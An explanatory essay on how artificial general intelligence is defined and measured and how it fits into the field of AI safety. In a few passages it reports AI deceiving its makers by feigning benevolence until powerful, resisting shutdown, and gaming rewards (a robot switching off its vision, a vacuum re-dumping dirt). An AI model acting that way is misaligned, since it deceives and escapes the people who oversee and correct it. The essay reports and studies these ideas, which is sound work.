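# Artificial General Intelligence and the Scope of AI Safety

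## How did AGI become part of AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field disagree about which harms it should address. Some include a lending algorithm that turns away qualified black applicants, or a chatbot that gives unsafe medical advice. Others reserve the term for work on the danger that people will build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI system with the breadth and level of ability of a human being. There is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.

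### The main terms

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, lacked generality and could not play checkers. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, while a human can learn to do both by watching them.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. People often confuse it with AGI, but a system's ability and its generality are separate. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, were general but "barely articulate", as George Musser put it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

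A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without malice or much intelligence. Suppose a robot vacuum is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again forever. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes this example from a standard textbook.

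Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. Its members work mostly on present harms, which are harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and bad advice. "Long-term risks" usually means severe harms from more capable systems. The label is awkward because some people who worry about those harms think they may be only a few years away.

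### Safety before AGI had a name

Worry about machines slipping out of control is about as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1949 that the more independence people give a learning machine, the more able it is to defy them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence.

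Some computer scientists were concerned with the safety of less general systems. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued, in a passage that Russell and colleagues quote, that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way of making them safe. They wanted to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, but they had the planning programs of the day in mind, and their proposal did not depend on human-level breadth. Roman Yampolskiy, who introduced the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011, also started from a list of failures by existing systems, though he expected such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI improved. AI safety therefore had a broad meaning from early on, which if anything is slightly older than the term "AGI", rather than starting with AGI and widening later.

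The people who spread the term AGI wanted to build it. They were a small group who kept working through the 1990s, when funding and respect for AI were low. Anyone who mentioned thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase", one of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recounts in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that their working title was *Real AI*, which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technology and its dangers.

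Goertzel acknowledged the name's defects. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is outside abstract mathematics. These defects did little damage while a few enthusiasts used the phrase to identify their shared cause, but they mattered more once other people tried to base research programmes and policies on it.

### Friendly AI

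The version of AI safety centred on AGI developed alongside the work of these builders. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI, and then came to fear what a superintelligent system might do. (The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.) In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a programme for what he called "Friendly AI", meaning systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Goertzel endorsed the document in its front matter, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

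One design rule in that text explains much of the later split. Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or holding false beliefs. He argued that such measures might work very well for a while but would then fail utterly, because AI could pass the human level and keep improving. To anyone who accepts this rule, most safety engineering on weak systems seems to address the wrong problem, but people who doubt that AI will get that far, or get there quickly, have no reason to accept it.

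A decade later Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the case in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and argued instead that a superintelligent system, whatever its goal, could find other uses for the energy and matter that humans need to survive. An unsafe system might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since being destroyed would keep it from its goal, so early good behaviour would prove little. They admitted that nobody knew how to build human-level AI or when it would come, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify starting work early. Part of their reasoning came from Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", published in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008, when people trying to build AGI and people worried about it still attended the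 same conferences.

The programme also drew objections from people who took AGI seriously. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that the institute had failed to see how much safe AI depends on the political process. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations from the US Congress to be "completely unworkable". It was unclear, even among people who agreed about the danger, whether making AI safe required law as well as design.

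The friendly-AI writers also considered ordinary harms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky open their essay with a bank whose mortgage algorithm never sees an applicant's race but still rejects black applicants, perhaps because it uses addresses as a stand-in. They ask for algorithms that people can inspect and predict, and for someone to take the blame when things go wrong, which is similar to what AI ethics researchers ask for today. Later in the same essay they turn to AGI, which they call "a qualitatively different class of problem". The designer of a toaster or a reactor can picture in advance what might happen inside it, but nobody can do that for a system working in thousands of unfamiliar situations, so its makers would have to verify what it is trying to do.

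### The open letter of 2015

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger public. Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that future AI could threaten human existence, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. Many AI researchers disliked the publicity. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter on research priorities that it had circulated at a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, sought common ground between signatories who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and others, including Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging their field's reputation.

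The common ground was a long list. In the document behind the letter, Russell and colleagues place unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software security under short-term priorities. The long-term priorities concern systems that learn with "human-like breadth" and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Four technical headings appear in both halves:

- verification, or proof that a system meets its formal specification
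- validity, or assurance that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly
- security against manipulation
- control once the system is running

The short-term and long-term halves differ in difficulty. In the short term, control means problems such as handing the wheel from a self-driving car to its driver. In the long term, it means coping with a system that has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Systems without that tendency are called "corrigible".

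They argued that a modest investment makes sense even if AGI is unlikely, as long as its probability is not negligible, much as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen. They also quoted a panel convened in 2008–09 by the main American AI association. The panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still recommended research on it. The letter collected more than 8,000 signatures, which is good evidence that researchers would accept a joint agenda. It is poor evidence of what they thought about AGI, since a person who cared only about privacy or driverless cars could sign in good faith.

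### Technical problems without AGI

The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, showed that researchers could study many of the same worries on ordinary machine learning systems. The paper is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

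The designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Or the designer may know what good behaviour is but be unable to check it often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones, and it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight). Other accidents arise in learning. A robot trying out mopping strategies should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

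None of these problems requires superintelligence, and in the view of Amodei and colleagues, extreme scenarios lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Yet their toy problems can resemble, on a far smaller scale, what the friendly-AI writers feared. An obvious way to protect the vase is to penalise the robot in proportion to the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But a robot with that penalty would resist every change to the room, including changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues expected their problems to become more important as systems gained ability and autonomy, and thought work on them would be useful against risks "both short- and long-term".

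Their paper loosened the tie between safety and AGI, but it drew another boundary. It separated accident risk, which they noted is what public discussions often call "AI safety", from related problems such as privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They strongly supported work on those problems but discussed them only briefly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests that boundary by matching three of the five problems to real cases and looking for aspects of the harm that the scheme does not adequately cover. The concern is fair, because looking for mistakes in the design process helps little when a system does exactly what its owner wanted and still hurts people.

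### The extinction statement of 2023

By 2023 large language models had made AI a subject of wide public discussion, and attention returned to the most severe risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was also the first-named author on the paper about cleaning robots. Leaders of Meta did not sign. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

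The single sentence of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not contain the term AGI. It also gives no mechanism, date or remedy, which helped so many people to sign it. The signatories agreed on how much the danger matters, but perhaps on little else. The organisers also acknowledged present harms. In the preamble, they recognised "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that the most severe ones were hard to raise in public. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of dealing with misinformation and malicious use as well as the threat to human existence.

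### Three questions and three answers

Arguments about AGI and safety often mix three questions: what AGI is and how anyone would recognise it, what the field of AI safety covers, and whether people who work on present harms and people who work on long-term risks should share an agenda, institutions and money. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone can find AGI hopelessly vague and still want safety researchers to work on preventing human extinction, a position the 2023 statement allows. It is also possible to expect AGI within five years and think that courts and consumer agencies should deal with biased lending without help from AI safety researchers.

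On the place of AGI itself, people give three broad answers.

Under one definition, AI safety is the effort to make AI at or above human level turn out well, and other harms belong to other specialists. The Singularity Institute worked from this definition from the early 2000s.

**AGI is one of several topics in AI safety.** It raises some problems of its own, but belongs on a list with weapons, jobs, privacy and ordinary malfunctions. Russell and colleagues wrote the clearest early list of this kind.

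Some people want AGI left out of the definition of AI safety because they distrust the idea and its uses. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes AGI as a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" with far too much influence on policy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complains that the loudest voices on existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Others, such as Amodei and colleagues, leave AGI out because they don't need it for their work. None of the five problems they describe depends on AGI, but they didn't object to people worrying about it, and they hoped their results would be useful to those people.

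## What do people mean by AGI?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. They differ over which people, which tasks, and whether the machine must do the work or only be able to do it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares companies' definitions. Microsoft describes AGI as the point where AI can match human performance "at all tasks", while Google DeepMind requires only that AI be at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, under which AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Microsoft and Google DeepMind leave open whether "human" means the best person at each task, a random person or some average. A system that outperforms people at only one task is not considered AGI. Google's search engine, for example, has recalled more facts than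 any individual for at least a decade.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier attempts to define AGI. It sets aside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, because the test mostly shows how easy people are to fool. It also sets aside definitions that require consciousness, because nobody knows how to detect it. The psychologist Gary Marcus had proposed five tests: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A system that fails one of these may not be AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough.

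### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ score would not work because it only shows where a person ranks in a group. Among machines, some might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the comparison group would change with every new model.

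They took their method from tests on animals. A psychologist cannot tell a rat what its goal is, so she rewards the behaviour she wants. In Legg and Hutter's version, an agent (anything that acts) and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

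where

- π is the agent, described by the rule it uses to choose actions from what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
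- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum Σ.

Υ (upsilon) is therefore a weighted total of how well the agent does across all environments. The weights fall quickly as the environment's program gets longer. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that some human intelligence tests already rely on it. In Raven's matrices, for example, the test-taker sees a row of shapes and must choose the next one by finding the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One odd effect of the weights is that competence on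 a hospital ward adds almost nothing to an agent's score, because no short program simulates a ward.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without anyone being able to prove it. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the answer but never reach it. The paper proposes a practical approximation that tests agents on a sample of environments.

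The definition has mostly been useful to theorists. It ranks agents on a single scale, with AIXI at the top, an ideal agent that Hutter had already described and that no real computer could run. It sets no threshold for AGI. It also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so a system that needs as much electricity as a city can score the same as one that runs on a phone.

### Learning new skills

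In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. As Fletcher and Khan summarize his argument, developers can "buy" skill by supplying enough data or tuning a system to one task. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. A test of skill would score them the same, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built in and how much experience it has had.

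This definition suits people who suspect that AI systems score well on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because the questions are familiar. Chollet also created ARC-AGI, a benchmark of small visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, similarly describes intelligence as adaptation by a system that lacks enough knowledge and resources.

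Efficiency is hard to measure in a large language model. Its training data covers a large part of the internet, so it is difficult to tell how much relevant practice it had before being given a "new" problem. The definition also omits what a system can already do, even though a model that learned chemistry very inefficiently can still solve chemistry problems.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a demanding standard because the systems must work largely on their own and do better than people, while most other definitions require only that they match people. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance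 of success within two years.

Wages and prices provide a readily available measure, and the definition does not depend on how the system works inside. Morris and colleagues like both features but see gaps. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. The definition also seems to require deployment. If law, custom or safety rules kept a system out of offices, it would produce little of the value that is supposed to identify it, even if it could do most office work.

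OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the earlier references to work and autonomy. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Leaked documents discussed by Fletcher and Khan showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had also used a cruder, financial definition, which tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor sign of general intelligence, since products without it, such as the iPhone, have also earned billions.

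Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This test comes closer to measuring ability than profit does, but it covers only paid work.

### Levels of AGI

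After reviewing older definitions, Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do at that standard. The tasks are mental ones, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and a system does not need a body. It only has to show that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it.

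| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo |
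| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein-structure program AlphaFold |

A general system is placed at a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Its performance is compared only with that of people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023 the group placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but were weaker at most other tasks. No general system had reached Level 2.

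Some disagreements about AGI can be described as disagreements over which level of the grid counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already were AGI, had something like Level 1 in mind. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2 best fits many of the remaining definitions and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

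The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is a weak point because nobody has agreed on a list of those tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that clear classification would need a standard one. They also class systems only as "narrow" or "general", so a system that does office work but cannot follow a film has to go in one category or the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) keeps the distinction between performance and generality but addresses this shortcoming by dividing generality into five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as depending on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

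### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and proposes a list of those abilities. Its many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Some of them disagree sharply about how close AGI is, but they agreed on a way to measure it.

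The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They grouped tests into narrow abilities when people who did well on one tended to do well on the others, then grouped the narrow abilities into broad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad domains and give each 10 points. They divide those points among narrower abilities, test a model on each, add up the results, and count a total of 100 as AGI.

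| Domain (10 points each) | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
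| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The reasoning domain, for example, gives 4 points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. It gives 2 each for deduction and for guessing what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation, so it scored 7 out of 10.

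OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but the method still shows unevenness that one overall impression of a chatbot would hide. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged" and warn that developers can mask the gaps. A model that cannot store new memories can reread a very long transcript each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. These workarounds help, but in their view rereading becomes slow and expensive and does not scale to work that builds up over weeks.

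The test measures thinking, so it leaves out motor skills and touch. It also leaves out specialised job skills, because it compares an AI with one educated person, not with everyone's combined expertise. Anyone can apply it by hand, using the best assessments available at the time. This keeps it from becoming outdated as a fixed set of questions would, but two graders may reach different totals.

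*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the theory gives the scheme a stable base, since the scheme's proponents cannot rewrite a century of psychology. But they still had to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how much weight to give each domain and how to combine the results. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1 point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable.

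### Comparing machines with measured people

Google DeepMind published its own scheme in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a group that includes both Legg and Morris, complain that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. They propose ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
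- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. Speed is not on the list. Burnell and colleagues think it matters but would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

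Their protocol has three stages. An evaluator first gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. The evaluator then gives the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the evaluator works out what share of the sample the system beats in each faculty and draws up a profile, with a margin of uncertainty around each result.

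Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results separate instead of adding them together. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system that beats the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, they advise further checks, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

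A system's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with adults in general. Most adults cannot program, so a system could write better code than half of them and still be of no use to a software company. Comparing a system with adults in general makes sense for abilities that everyone has, such as attention, but is of little use for judging trained skills.

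Tools also complicate the comparison between AI systems and people. Modern AI systems come with web search and other programs, and Burnell and colleagues would test each system together with its tools, since outsiders often cannot separate them. But if a system looks up a historical date during a memory test, the evaluator learns only that it can search. They say the human participants should at least have the same tools.

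They published the framework with hypothetical profiles and no results for any real system. Good tests did not yet exist for much of what it covers. In a shorter announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas that most lacked them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

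### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

Two evaluators can agree on the ten domains, the tests and every result, yet disagree about whether a system is AGI because they combine the scores differently. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 in eight domains and 10 in the other two. Its average is (8 × 95 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 78. If the threshold for AGI is 75, the system passes when judged by its average but falls far short when judged by its lowest score.

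Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that these two rules belong to one family. For scores s_1 to s_n, the general formula is

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p decreases without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies all four rules to the jagged system and to one that scores 70 in every domain.

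| Rule | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 78 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 61 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 35 | 70 |
| Weakest domain (p → −∞) | 10 | 70 |

The average ranks the jagged system first, while the other rules rank it last. The choice of rule also affects what counts as progress. If one of the jagged system's weak domains improves from 10 to 40, its average rises by only 3 points, to 81, while its geometric mean rises from 61 to about 70. Its score under the weakest-domain rule stays at 10 because the other weak domain hasn't improved.

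Fourati argues that average scores make AI systems look more capable than they are. In people, abilities depend on one another, and a person with no long-term memory could hardly live as a generally intelligent adult. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point about their own total score. They describe an imaginary system that scores 90 overall but 0 for memory storage, and say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

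Fourati's remedy is to average M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 (Fourati's figure for the total) to 24. These lower numbers need caution because both models score zero in at least one domain, and a geometric or harmonic mean that includes a zero is itself zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because of that substitution, and a different tiny number would change it. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence for the measure, because a scoring rule can come close to the results of one benchmark by chance.

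The right rule depends on the purpose. An employer who can send each task to whichever system does it best may reasonably judge a system by its average ability, or even by its strongest abilities. Someone who wants one system to run a project alone for a month should judge it by its weakest ability among those the project needs. Burnell and colleagues lean towards this stricter view when they ask for a result above the median in every faculty.

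### General compared with what?

The same difficulty arises earlier, in choosing the tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four more things. Majumdar writes the complete statement as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, μ (here a probability distribution) is how often each task comes up, Π is how performance is scored, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, time and tools.

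μ matters because the same system can pass or fail depending on which tasks are in the test. Any system that does better on some tasks than on others can pass a test consisting only of a task it does well, but it fails a test consisting only of a task it does badly.

Majumdar then shows that mixtures of tasks are fragile too. Suppose the definition lets a system fail on 5% of tasks. Adding enough of one task it fails to make up 6% of the test disqualifies the system, even though the other 94% of the test is the same as before. The theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, so Majumdar overstates the result by calling such changes "arbitrarily small". A system that never failed on the old test would still qualify under this definition after any change smaller than 5%.

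Majumdar proves that if a system must do well on average for every possible mixture of tasks, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task, since one possible mixture contains only that task. This is the weakest-domain rule again, applied to individual tasks instead of domains. The argument also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, because its weights are one particular choice of μ, which gives nearly all the weight to simple environments.

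The mathematics is sound, but its practical force is limited. The same proof would show that nobody is a good driver in an absolute sense, since every driver would fail on some road in some weather. Countries can still issue driving licences because they have agreed on a test. Majumdar's argument shows that a claim about AGI should specify its tasks, scoring and budget, but not that people could never agree on them. Contracts, forecasts and laws that use the term without these details leave most of the claim unspecified.

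Another theorem is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This follows from a general result that rules out perfect automatic checks for almost any interesting fact about what programs do, although engineers still test particular programs.

### Is there one general ability?

The choice of tests would matter less if AI systems that did well on one test tended to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's mental test results a century ago, and proposed that a single factor, g, explained it. If the pattern held for AI, almost any sensible mix of tests would rank systems in much the same order.

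*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for such a factor by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the single combination of scores that best explains the variation between models. That combination explained 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in human tests.

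Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen and removed the trend. The single factor still explained 77%. This is reasonably good evidence that the abilities these benchmarks measure are correlated, even with so few models. A study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a single factor explained 66%.

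Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as laboratories have specialised. It explained 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, 77% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from after September 2024, which were tested on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks. Four models are too few to test whether a second factor had appeared, and the decline is plausible but far from certain.

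Krakauer's bolder claim is that models seem to gain one ability at the expense of another, because 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turn negative after the general factor is removed. Much of this negative correlation is arithmetic. Subtracting the average of five scores from each score leaves remainders that add up to zero, so when some are positive, others have to be negative. With five equally weighted tests of equal spread, the average correlation between the remainders would be −0.25 even without trade-offs, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports.

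A strong general factor would not show that a system is general in the sense most people mean. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can miss a large gap they all share, even if they improve together on the tests they are given. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a test of this ability would add nothing to a factor that compared them. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, sight or hearing.

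### Which definitions track danger?

None of these definitions measures a system's aims, its access to the world or the safeguards around it, and some leave these out on purpose. Legg and Hutter's formula counts reward, whatever the reward is for. The robot vacuum that dumps dirt out so that it can clean it up again would score well because it collects plenty of reward. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. They say that its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values will strongly affect its safety, but they leave both for other work.

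OpenAI's charter comes closer to what safety researchers worry about, because "highly autonomous" systems act with little supervision. But we can't tell from a system's autonomy what it is trying to achieve. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from performance and generality, as something people partly choose when they decide how to use a system. A capable model can be used to answer questions, or its owner can give it a bank account and tell it to run a business. It may score the same on a test of ability in both cases, but it can do far more damage in the second.

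Majumdar's definition is unusual in requiring a system to obey a set of constraints, which may include safety rules, on nearly all of its tasks. This requirement measures behaviour during a test, so a system with bad aims might still meet it. The definition also excludes a highly capable system that often breaks the rules, although that is the kind of system people worried about AGI fear most.

A system that learns, plans and remembers over months could pursue a harmful aim in more ways than one that forgets everything overnight, but some harms don't require general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Others could attack power grids and banks, keep themselves running and defend their own existence, or carry out AI research without human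 help. The virus-making system might score badly on memory, hearing and social understanding. A system could also score 100 with only a well-educated adult's knowledge of virology, which is not enough to make such a virus. Assessing whether a system could help cause a pandemic therefore requires testing its biology skills and finding out who can use it and what would stop them from causing harm.

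## Has AGI already arrived, and who decides?

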